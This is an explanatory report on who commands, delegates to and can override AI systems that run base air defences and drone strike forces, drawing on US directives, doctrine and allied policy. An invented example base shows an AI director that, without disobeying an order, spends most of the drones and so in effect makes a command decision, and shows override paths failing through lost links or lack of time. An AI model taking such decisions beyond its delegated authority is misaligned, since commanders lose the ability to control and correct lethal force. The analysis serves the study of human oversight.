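# Command of fortified sites and strike forces directed by AI: who gives the orders and who can override them

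## What it means for an AI to direct a fortress or a strike force

An AI-directed force is a military force in which an artificial intelligence system assigns tasks to sensors, weapons or units, regardless of what human approval it needs before anything fires. A fixed defence consists of the radars, guns and missiles that protect a base, a border or a ship. A strike force goes out to attack, as a group of armed drones does when it flies beyond the defended area. Several armies own machines that do parts of either job, but no government appears to have publicly placed a whole fortified site and its strike units under one AI. Who would give such a force its orders, and who could overrule the AI, must therefore be inferred from these partial systems and from the way armies already divide the work of ordering an attack.

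### Command and control

Soldiers use "command and control", or C2, as a single phrase, but command and control are different jobs. Command is the legal authority to set a force's aims and give it orders. Control is the direction of the force as events unfold, within those orders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, in which command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control modifies the conditions as the situation changes. They add that this account does not specify who or what performs each function. An analyst can therefore describe a machine taking over a function without first settling whether military doctrine permits it.

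Air defence illustrates the difference between command and control. Crews work under a standing order about when they may shoot, and the Army Study Guide, a website of training material for US soldiers, lists its three settings. Under "weapons free" crews may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. Choosing the setting is command, and judging whether a particular radar contact meets it is control. An officer who moves a site from tight to free changes what every launcher there may shoot at without picking any target.

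Commanders usually delegate some of this, meaning they grant authority to act within stated limits and can withdraw it. An override is an order by an authorised person that stops or changes what a machine is doing.

### One attack, step by step

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an urgent attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that soldiers call the kill chain. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), has a similar list for shooting down incoming missiles. Both lists fit a sequence of seven steps: detection, identification, choice of target, choice of weapon, approval, launch and damage assessment.

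Before a surveillance drone detects a vehicle under some trees, a person has decided where it should look and which kinds of target matter most. If software makes those decisions instead, some authority passes to the software. Richard and colleagues argue that an AI agent that selects its own sources acquires decision rights, because its selection determines what information the commander has to reason from.

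The next step is identification, which Air Force doctrine divides into three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, then, where possible, what it intends to do. An analyst can look at the pictures, ask for a second sensor or reject the label. If the sensors lose the vehicle, the staff may have to fix its position again, or even find it again.

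Then a person or a machine chooses the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines target selection as the identification of an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A human staff checks the lorry against the rules of engagement, the list of places the force may not strike and an estimate of the harm to people nearby. Any of these checks can end the attack. The choice of weapon comes next and depends on range, fuel, weather, enemy defences and what else is in the air. A person can ask for a smaller warhead, or decide that the lorry does not merit diverting a drone from another task.

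Arguments about military AI usually concern the approval step. According to the Air Force, working out the attack and getting it approved can take longer than any other step because the staff must satisfy so many requirements. For missions in the daily plan, the joint force commander approves the plan first, and the authority to engage then normally passes to the weapons' operators, so a person may have approved an attack hours before the crew carries it out.

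At launch, somebody confirms once more that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. The operator can still refuse or abort. After launch, a human can change the decision only if the weapon can receive a message and act on it. In the Army's list, damage assessment includes "Reengage as necessary", so assessing one shot can lead to another. Software that classifies the first shot as a miss and fires again has completed the whole sequence by itself.

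The steps can overlap. According to Air Force doctrine, when the aircraft that spots a target can also attack it, finding and fixing happen almost together, and the later steps may need no lengthy approval. The doctrine is about crewed and remotely piloted aircraft, but an AI connected to both the sensors and the launchers would shorten the sequence in the same way, leaving fewer natural pauses in which a person might object.

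### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in approving an attack. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the attack while it is under way. If the officer at the console fainted, the attack would not happen under the first arrangement but would go ahead under the other two.

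U.S. Department of Defense policy calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is autonomous but lets people intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, roughly equates the semi-autonomous kind with a human in the loop and the supervised kind with a human on the loop.

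A missile that an operator has aimed at one particular ship counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back over the last kilometres. The operator was in the loop for the choice of target but not for the flight. A claim that a human is "in the loop" therefore means little unless the reader knows which step it refers to.

The political scientist Horowitz noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that US policy does not contain. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The same Bloomberg article, carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that the US military had revised its targeting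 doctrine in April without publishing it. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a human on the loop. The two statements are compatible, since the official described present practice and the chapter describes a later stage, but the chapter envisages less human control.

### Why the two kinds of force differ

A fixed defence has most advantages except time to respond. It guards an area that its crews have surveyed and watched for months. Cables can link its radars, launchers and control room. Many of its targets are missiles or drones with nobody aboard, although it can still misidentify a friendly aircraft and shoot it down.

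Defenders may have only a few minutes to respond to a missile attack. A hypersonic weapon travels at five times the speed of sound or more, which is about 1.7 kilometres a second near the ground, so one detected by radar at 100 kilometres arrives in about a minute. A cruise missile is slower but can fly below the radar's horizon for most of its approach. If it flies at 50 metres, a radar on a 20-metre mast cannot detect it until it is just under 50 kilometres away, which leaves roughly three minutes at 250 metres a second. Attackers also try to send more than the defence can handle. The Army manual describes the "complex integrated attack", in which different kinds of missile and aircraft arrive at nearly the same moment from several directions and heights. If 30 objects appear with three minutes to go, an officer who must approve every shot has six seconds for each, without allowing any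 time for second shots at those that got through.

A strike force usually starts with more time than a fortress does. The Air Force generally begins detailed planning 72 hours before a day's missions, and lawyers, analysts and commanders can all review a target in that period. Urgent strikes, however, may have to go from detection to attack in minutes. The harder problems come after launch, when the drones enter territory that their makers and operators know less well, among people and vehicles that nobody has catalogued, and jamming may cut the radio link.

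Targets can also change after operators approve them. Just Security describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Under the American definitions, an operator may select a particular formation as a specific target group, but a model of tank is too general. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to take cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, or whether the operator's choice of target lapsed when the formation broke up.

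The usual problem at a base is that the officer can reach the weapon but has no time to think, while the officer responsible for distant drones may have had hours to think but can no longer contact them. This difference is not absolute, because enemies also jam and hack air defence networks, and some defences use launchers well away from the site they protect.

### An example base

To illustrate the roles, this example uses an invented base with several radars, a stock of interceptor missiles and 60 strike drones. Software called the AI director receives data from every sensor and can send tasks to every radar, launcher and drone. A duty officer at a console in the operations room can halt the software. The base commander ranks above the duty officer and is responsible for the site and the drones, but may be asleep or away from a screen. A higher headquarters hundreds of kilometres away sets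 the rules of engagement and can overrule the base commander.

One night the radars pick up 30 missiles and drones coming in from the sea, and a reconnaissance aircraft finds the lorries that launched them. The AI director could have any of three jobs.

| Decision | Adviser | Supervised controller | Acting commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot at an incoming missile | Duty officer approves each shot that the AI recommends | AI fires unless the duty officer halts it | AI fires under rules that it has set |
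| Send drones against the lorries | Base commander decides, using a plan that the AI drafted | Base commander decides, and the AI assigns drones to lorries | AI decides whether to attack |
| Respond when a lorry moves | An operator redirects the drone | AI redirects the drone inside the commander's limits | AI may widen the limits |
| Keep weapons for tomorrow | Base commander sets the reserve | Base commander sets it and the AI keeps to it | AI sets the reserve |

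The software could be identical in all three columns, with only its permissions differing, and an engineer might move the base from one column to the next by changing a setting. Just Security describes a smaller-scale precedent, the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each engagement. The drones could run as autonomous weapons, but reportedly run as semi-autonomous ones because their makers and users have chosen to run them that way.

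An AI that only advises is safe in one sense, because no weapon fires without a person's consent. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, doubts that consent is enough. Its spring 2026 article, *The Autonomous Conductor?*, compares a commander to an orchestra conductor, who sets the tempo and leaves the notes to the players. It warns that the conductor may stay on the podium while the score and the cues come from elsewhere. Software that offers a tired officer two options has already removed the others. The officer may also accept its recommendation despite evidence that should prompt doubt, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The article cites reports from Gaza that some AI-supported targeting decisions took as little as 20 seconds.

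In the middle column, an AI that has been given only control can end up making command decisions. Suppose the AI director sends 50 of the 60 drones after the lorries because that gives the best chance of destroying them all. Nobody has disobeyed an order, but the base commander now has ten drones left for whatever the higher headquarters wants at dawn, so the machine has in effect made a decision about the aims of the force. A fixed reserve, as in the last row of the table, would prevent this particular case, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. Commanders who give human subordinates a purpose and limits and leave the method to them, a practice armies call mission command, face the same problem, though they can usually expect the subordinate to call before spending nearly everything.

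The situation in the third column might come about through pre-delegation, in which a superior grants authority in advance for use if nobody can reach them. For example, the base commander is dead, the line to higher headquarters is down, and standing instructions leave the AI director to carry on. "Acting commander" describes what the machine would then be doing, but leaves open whether any law would recognise it as a commander.

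Definitions written for weapons are also harder to apply to an AI director. The interceptors and drones are weapons, and one can ask whether an operator selected each one's target. The AI director plans, ranks and assigns, but fires nothing itself. Just Security notes that autonomy may in future lie less in the single weapon than in a network of connected platforms, and finds it unclear where AI planning agents fall under the American categories.

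### Three questions about any such force

Someone must decide in advance who may give orders at the example base, including whether the duty officer may launch the drones or only the interceptors, and whether an instruction from the AI director counts as an order to the human crews who fuel and arm them.

More people can be given the power to stop an attack than the power to order one, and many would want it that way. A duty officer who is not authorized to send the drones might still be allowed to call them back. But an enemy who gained access to the officer's console could call them back too, so letting too many people stop the weapons would leave the base poorly defended. The higher headquarters might also order the attack to continue after the duty officer has halted it, so the software needs a rule for which instruction takes priority.

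Does the stop arrive in time? An override works only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to send the order + time for the machine to obey < time left*

An operator can call off a weapon only if there is enough time to notice the mistake, be sure of it and get the order through. For an interceptor, that time ends when it hits. If it takes 25 seconds to arrive, and the duty officer needs 20 seconds to see that a track is really a friendly aircraft and 15 more to be sure, the order will come too late even if a cable carries it instantly. For a drone on a 40-minute flight, the same 35 seconds are trivial unless the radio link fails. If it fails after 15 minutes, the drone can't be called off after that, and nobody at the base may know this until it happens. (These figures are made up, but the same limit applies to any weapon.) The AI itself affects how long the operator takes to notice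 a mistake and be sure of it. Richard and colleagues argue that opaque, adaptive software that delegates tasks to other software weakens the operator's understanding of what is going on and shortens the time for intervening. They conclude that the presence of an operator is not enough to show that there is human oversight.

### Which parts exist

Automatic air defences and some weapons that find their own targets have been in service for decades. Just Security dates the Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects and attacks enemy radars, to the early 1990s, and considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The evidence for more recent cases is weaker. Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. Some analysts called the Turkish Kargu-2 drone fully autonomous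 because of how a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, by contrast, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, though the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but noted that the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

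Most of the command software that armies have announced informs or advises. Russia is reportedly introducing Svod, a system that, according to Project Ploughshares, appears designed to combine data from drones, sensors and reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. At the example base, that would fall in the adviser's column.

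Despite its name, the Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon is setting up is a headquarters for drones and robots with a four-star officer, not an AI, in charge. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the headquarters to reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. Secret programmes may go further, but the publicly known systems are weapons that can pick targets, swarms that one operator can supervise and software that drafts plans, and people still hold the command that would join them.

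## Who may give, delegate and cancel orders under present rules

No government appears to have published rules for an AI that runs a whole base. Officers at such a base would have to rely on rules about single weapons, their ordinary chain of command and any instructions from their superiors. The American rules are a good place to start because they name the officials who must approve a weapon.

The main rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It is department policy, not a statute. A deputy secretary of defense approved each version, and a later deputy secretary can change or drop any part of it. However, the defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of a change.

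### A standard for design

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. An officer who has studied the airspace around the example base and switches on its interceptors for the night may have exercised enough judgment over everything they shoot down before morning. But if the enemy's lorries are parked in a village, the same officer might need to look at each one before sending the drones.

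This phrase came through the 2023 revision unchanged, as Scharre (2023) pointed out in *NOTEWORTHY*, a clause-by-clause commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Other wording became softer. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, and now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The new glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission.

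The glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". On a plain reading, the AI director at the example base cannot be the operator who selects a target. If the director chooses a lorry and sends its coordinates to a drone, and no officer has chosen that lorry, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, even if its own software is simple.

It is less clear whether the directive covers the AI director itself. Since 2023 the directive has expressly excluded autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the director has no warhead. But the directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to work. Software that chooses targets for 60 drones may well count as such equipment, but software that only drafts plans for an officer probably does not. If so, the base could install an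 AI adviser without the directive applying to it.

### Limits, lost links and the off switch

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the added limit on area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons with no bounds in time or geography. The directive gives no figures, so the limit could be ten minutes over one valley or a month over a whole sea, although reviewers might object to the longer period.

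The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons for unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not choose and attack any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could still attack the lorry its operator had picked, but it could not look for another. A design that did not meet this condition needed approval from senior officials.

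The 2023 text has no such clause and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon now needs senior approval if its makers intend it to act autonomously in any mode, and a drone built to find new targets when the link drops has such a mode. But the old clause required weapons to be designed to behave in a particular way, while the present exemption depends on what the makers intend. Neither version requires a drone to turn back when it loses contact.

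The provisions on switching a weapon off are just as general. Trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate "system functions" and must be able to see what state the weapon is in. The 2023 directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The directive sets no time limit for deactivation and does not require that it work on a weapon in flight. Operator-supervised weapons must by definition let a person end an engagement in time, but the directive does not limit the Pentagon to supervised weapons.

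It also does not specify the rank of the person who may stop a weapon, or which instruction the software should follow when the duty officer and the higher headquarters disagree. The duty officer must obey the headquarters under the ordinary duty to obey a superior.

### Who approves the weapon

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, three people must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment instead of the research official.

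These officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the weapon is fielded, they also check that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming would help the base after an incident, but would not help the duty officer while it was happening.

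Senior review covers a type of weapon and a kind of use. People in the chain of command separately give the authority to fire, and they must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive connects the two by requiring combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, to use each weapon in keeping with its approval. They must also prevent anyone from modifying or using it in ways that fall outside the exemptions without new approval. A base commander who had the AI director's permissions changed to a setting the approval did not cover would breach the directive.

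An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside what officials approved. This rule is easier to apply to a missile that changes once in five years than to software that changes every few weeks. Many small updates could together transform the AI director without any one of them being substantial enough to require a new review.

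The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Scharre describes as effectively an escape clause. The 2012 version listed three officials who "may request" a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 version lists four, joined by "or", so in theory any one of them can now request a waiver alone. The 2012 version also included a sentence barring any waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version omits it, but another part of the directive still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of the autonomous weapons they acquire or modify.

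Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer that September. Few weapons may have needed the review, or the department may not disclose the results.

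### Why a fortress gets more freedom than a strike force

The directive exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from senior review, mainly those that protect places or vehicles with people in them. A weapon defending a base qualifies only if an operator can intervene, its targets are equipment ("materiel") rather than people, and the attack is urgent or too large to handle otherwise. An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment, and the department must now have a procedure for documenting why the exemption applies.

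Applied to the example base, the text gives roughly these results:

| What happens | Senior review of the weapon? |
|---|---|
| The AI fires interceptors at incoming missiles while the duty officer can intervene | No |
| The AI fires on soldiers crossing the fence, choosing them itself | Yes, because the targets are people |
| Interceptors protect an outpost that has no personnel | Yes, because the exemption for installations requires personnel |
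| Drones attack lorries that an operator has selected | No, if the drones have no autonomous mode |
| Drones search a district and attack any lorry of the right model | Yes, because a model is not a specific group of targets |
| A supervised escort shoots down interceptors that threaten the strike drones | No |

The same AI can therefore choose targets without senior review when it defends the base, but needs that review when it attacks. Once the missiles are down, the lorries that launched them are an ordinary strike target, even if they are still dangerous, because destroying them no longer intercepts an attack on the site.

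A target can count as "materiel" even with a crew inside, since Scharre gives aircraft and vehicles as examples of objects that these weapons may target. The exemption makes it easier to field a weapon that shoots down bombers on its own, and it relies on the identification step to keep friendly aircraft safe.

The 2023 revision also allows a supervised launcher to defend a crewed base over a network from somewhere else. Scharre reads the 2012 exemption as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as personnel, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Keeping launchers away from the base may be sensible air defence, since attackers will aim at them, but it gives up manual shutdown, the one kind of override that an enemy cannot jam.

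Strike forces also benefit, because supervised autonomous weapons may now defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations without senior review. Scharre found it interesting that this exemption omits the conditions about local defence and urgent attacks. Without them, the text does not limit how far from the drones these weapons may shoot or how imminent the threat must be. It does require an operator who can intervene, which is much harder to guarantee over enemy territory than inside a perimeter fence.

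### The presidential memorandum and the overdue update

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One clause denies suppliers the power to switch off military AI, but the memorandum otherwise addresses command mostly in its definitions.

The chain of command is "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective. In American legal usage an individual is ordinarily a human being, so the succession seems to exclude an AI acting commander. The definition does not prohibit the humans in the chain from assigning tasks to a machine, and it does not settle whether they may pre-delegate authority to one.

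The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". A button that halts every drone would satisfy this definition, but a monthly review of the records followed by a software patch arguably would too, because the memorandum does not specify who must act or how soon. It uses a separate term, steerability, for shaping a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command", but adds no detail on overrides.

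The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a fierce argument in Washington, centred on this relatively obscure directive, over whether the government has adequate safeguards for bombing with the help of AI.

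As of early December 2026, the department did not appear to have published a new version of the directive. It may have issued one without releasing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. The memorandum repealed its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and its accompanying guidance, but not the directive. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public statement of the rules, and every exemption described above could change when the department replaces it.

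### The unpublished targeting doctrine

US joint targeting doctrine covers how military staffs decide what to fire at. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so the account below of the April 2026 revision relies on a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV.

The new chapter on the future describes AI initiating actions while humans monitor. It goes further in saying that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and does not authorize any weapon. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not provide.

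The doctrine keeps the conventional rule that commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools their staff uses. An officer could therefore remain responsible for strikes that a machine started and the officer only watched.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human stays in the loop and that the department's AI does not select targets by itself. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with automatic air defence. Scharre names the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot among the weapons that have modes with varying autonomy, and the directive includes an exemption for supervised weapons that choose their own targets. The official may not regard that older software as AI, or may have been thinking only of the planning tools that the department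 announced the same day. Either way, a press statement does not bind a commander as a directive does.

### A headquarters for drones

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, described it as the American military's 12th combatant command. Most of what officials have said about it concerns supplying autonomous forces, not directing them in battle.

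Under American law, the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commanders direct them in operations. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that the new command would have "service-like authorities" and would speed up the adoption of robotic systems. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, confirms that the department has approved the command's mission. Most of that mission is working with industry to build and sustain large quantities of cheap uncrewed equipment. It also includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean that the command would supply ready units to other commanders or that it would lead them itself.

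U.S. Special Operations Command is the likely model for Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth described budget and purchasing powers like those of Special Operations Command. That command trains and equips commandos worldwide, but by statute each regional commander controls missions in that region unless the president or the secretary of defense directs otherwise. If Autonomous Warfare Command works the same way, strike drones in the Pacific will come under the Pacific commander's chain of command, and the higher headquarters that can overrule the officers at the example base will be a regional one.

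Unlike commandos, drones run on software that their supplier may go on maintaining after they leave for the theatre. If engineers at Autonomous Warfare Command send out an update that changes how the AI director ranks targets, they change how the force will fight without giving anyone an order. The 2023 directive requires testing after such changes, and a new senior review if the changes take the weapon outside its approval, but it does not give the regional commander a veto over them.

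Besides setting dates for nominating a commander and starting operations, the memo of 30 November gave the project team, Project Agincourt, until 4 December 2026 to send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics, and until 31 December to consult Congress about the command's special powers. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army had already ordered the creation of a U.S. Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October.

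Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon needs a new law to create a unified combatant command. Vincent writes that it does. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did when he re-established U.S. Space Command in 2019. That precedent favours the National Law Review's account. The Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and the command's budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

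Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a U.S. Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, service components, career fields and authority over operational testing, but with more limited purchasing powers than under Hegseth's plan. In early October the provision was only in the Senate's version, and the National Law Review left open whether the final act would include it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July that a Senate panel had also backed rules on AI and autonomous weapons, which also have no force until they become law. Under the memo of 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act, so the Pentagon evidently did not yet regard the legislation as settled.

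### Britain, NATO and China

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon live or set limits before it starts operating. Like the American standard, this lets the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances. The statement also requires clear human responsibility for an AI system and defined means of control throughout its life. *JSP 936*, the ministry's internal rules on dependable AI, issued in November 2024, makes named senior officers answerable for how their organisations use the technology. The 2022 statement has no counterpart to the American exemption for fixed defences, so a British base and a British strike force would face the same broad test.

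NATO adopted six principles for military AI in its October 2021 strategy and kept them when it revised the strategy in July 2024. The principle on governability calls for appropriate interaction between humans and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It closely follows the Pentagon's principle on governability.

Who may cancel an order depends more on NATO's ordinary doctrine than on its AI principles. Member governments keep full command of their forces and transfer only limited authority over them to a NATO commander. At a multinational base, the NATO commander could order drones to launch, and the country that owned them could refuse or take them back. The AI principles do not cover what the software should do if it receives both instructions.

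China's most specific proposal is in a July 2022 working paper for the UN talks in Geneva. The paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can evolve on its own beyond what people expect. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time.

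Taken literally, "at any time" is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, because nobody can suspend a drone that no signal reaches. But the paper is a diplomatic proposal, not an instruction to Chinese forces, and a weapon might escape a ban by lacking just one of the features it lists as unacceptable. China does not appear to have published an equivalent of the American directive that names the officials who approve a weapon. Its constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces, overall responsibility for the commission's work. China has not made public how far down the chain of command an officer may pass authority to an AI.

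### Who may authorise, delegate and cancel

The entries in italics mark what the public documents leave unsaid.

| Rule or body | Authorise | Delegate | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: approving a weapon | Three senior officials, twice, unless an exemption or waiver applies | *Whether they may pass on this power* | *Whether and how they withdraw an approval* |
| Directive 3000.09: fixed defence | Commanders, under the rules of engagement | A supervised AI may choose materiel targets in local defence | The operator; *rank and speed of the stop* |
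| Directive 3000.09: strike force | Commanders, with an operator selecting targets unless senior officials have approved an autonomous weapon | Within intended limits of time and area; *how wide these may be* | The operator; *whether the stop must work after launch or after the link fails* |
| NSPM-11 | Individuals in the chain of command | *What they may hand to an AI* | "Corrective action as needed"; *by whom and how soon* |
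| 2026 targeting doctrine, as Bloomberg reported it | Commanders answer for priorities, effects and timing | AI may one day initiate actions; *on what conditions* | *Who may stop an action that AI has begun* |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | A four-star officer, after Senate confirmation; *whether this officer commands in a theatre* | *Division of authority with regional commanders* | *Who may reverse a software update in wartime* |
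| Britain, 2022 | People with clear responsibility for the system | The weapon may act within limits that people set; *how wide* | Through defined means of control; *which officer* |
| NATO | Member governments, then the NATO commander within the authority they transfer | The NATO commander, within that authority; *how much an AI may receive* | Governments can withdraw their forces; *which order the software obeys* |
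| China, 2022 proposal | Humans must keep control; *which officers* | *Whether and how far officers may delegate to an AI* | People must be able to suspend the weapon at any time; *which people* |

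## The view that a person must decide each attack

Current rules leave much to the discretion of commanders and ministries. The Red Cross, campaigners and many governments want a treaty that would limit that discretion. Their usual standard is "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand each use of force and be able to decide on it. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) describes the treaty they want. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people, and would require such control over all others.

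The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* quotes Cordula Droege, a Red Cross official, who denies wanting to outlaw every autonomous weapon and speaks of "red lines that should never be crossed". In May 2021, the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, the time, the area and the number of strikes. Armies would also have to keep these weapons away from civilians and ensure that an operator could intervene in time.

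These limits are meant to preserve human judgment over "a specific attack", but that phrase could cover anything from one drone hitting one lorry to a 40-minute mission against every launcher in a valley. On the strictest version of this view, an officer must choose each target. The Red Cross position could allow the longer mission if the limits are tight enough.

### Judgments about particular circumstances

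The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, they must compare the expected civilian harm with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A camera cannot detect military advantage. One of the lorries that fired on the example base is an important target if it carries two more missiles, but destroying it may achieve very little if it is empty and out of fuel. The expected civilian harm rises if the driver parks beside a clinic, and the law protects the crew if they climb out with their hands up.

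The protocol places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Red Cross paper for diplomats, warns that the users of an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when or where. An officer who does not know this cannot weigh a particular harm against a particular advantage, and may not notice that the attack should stop. The Red Cross thinks recent AI has made this more urgent. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes its statement on the potential of AI systems to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test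 or use them.

One objection to this view is that armies have long fired at things they cannot see. A gun crew may shell a wood without knowing who has entered it since the firing began. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the Red Cross answers that a bullet follows a predictable path, whereas an autonomous weapon can be unpredictable. A shell lands roughly where the gunners aimed it, but a drone searching for launchers may attack anything in its area that resembles one.

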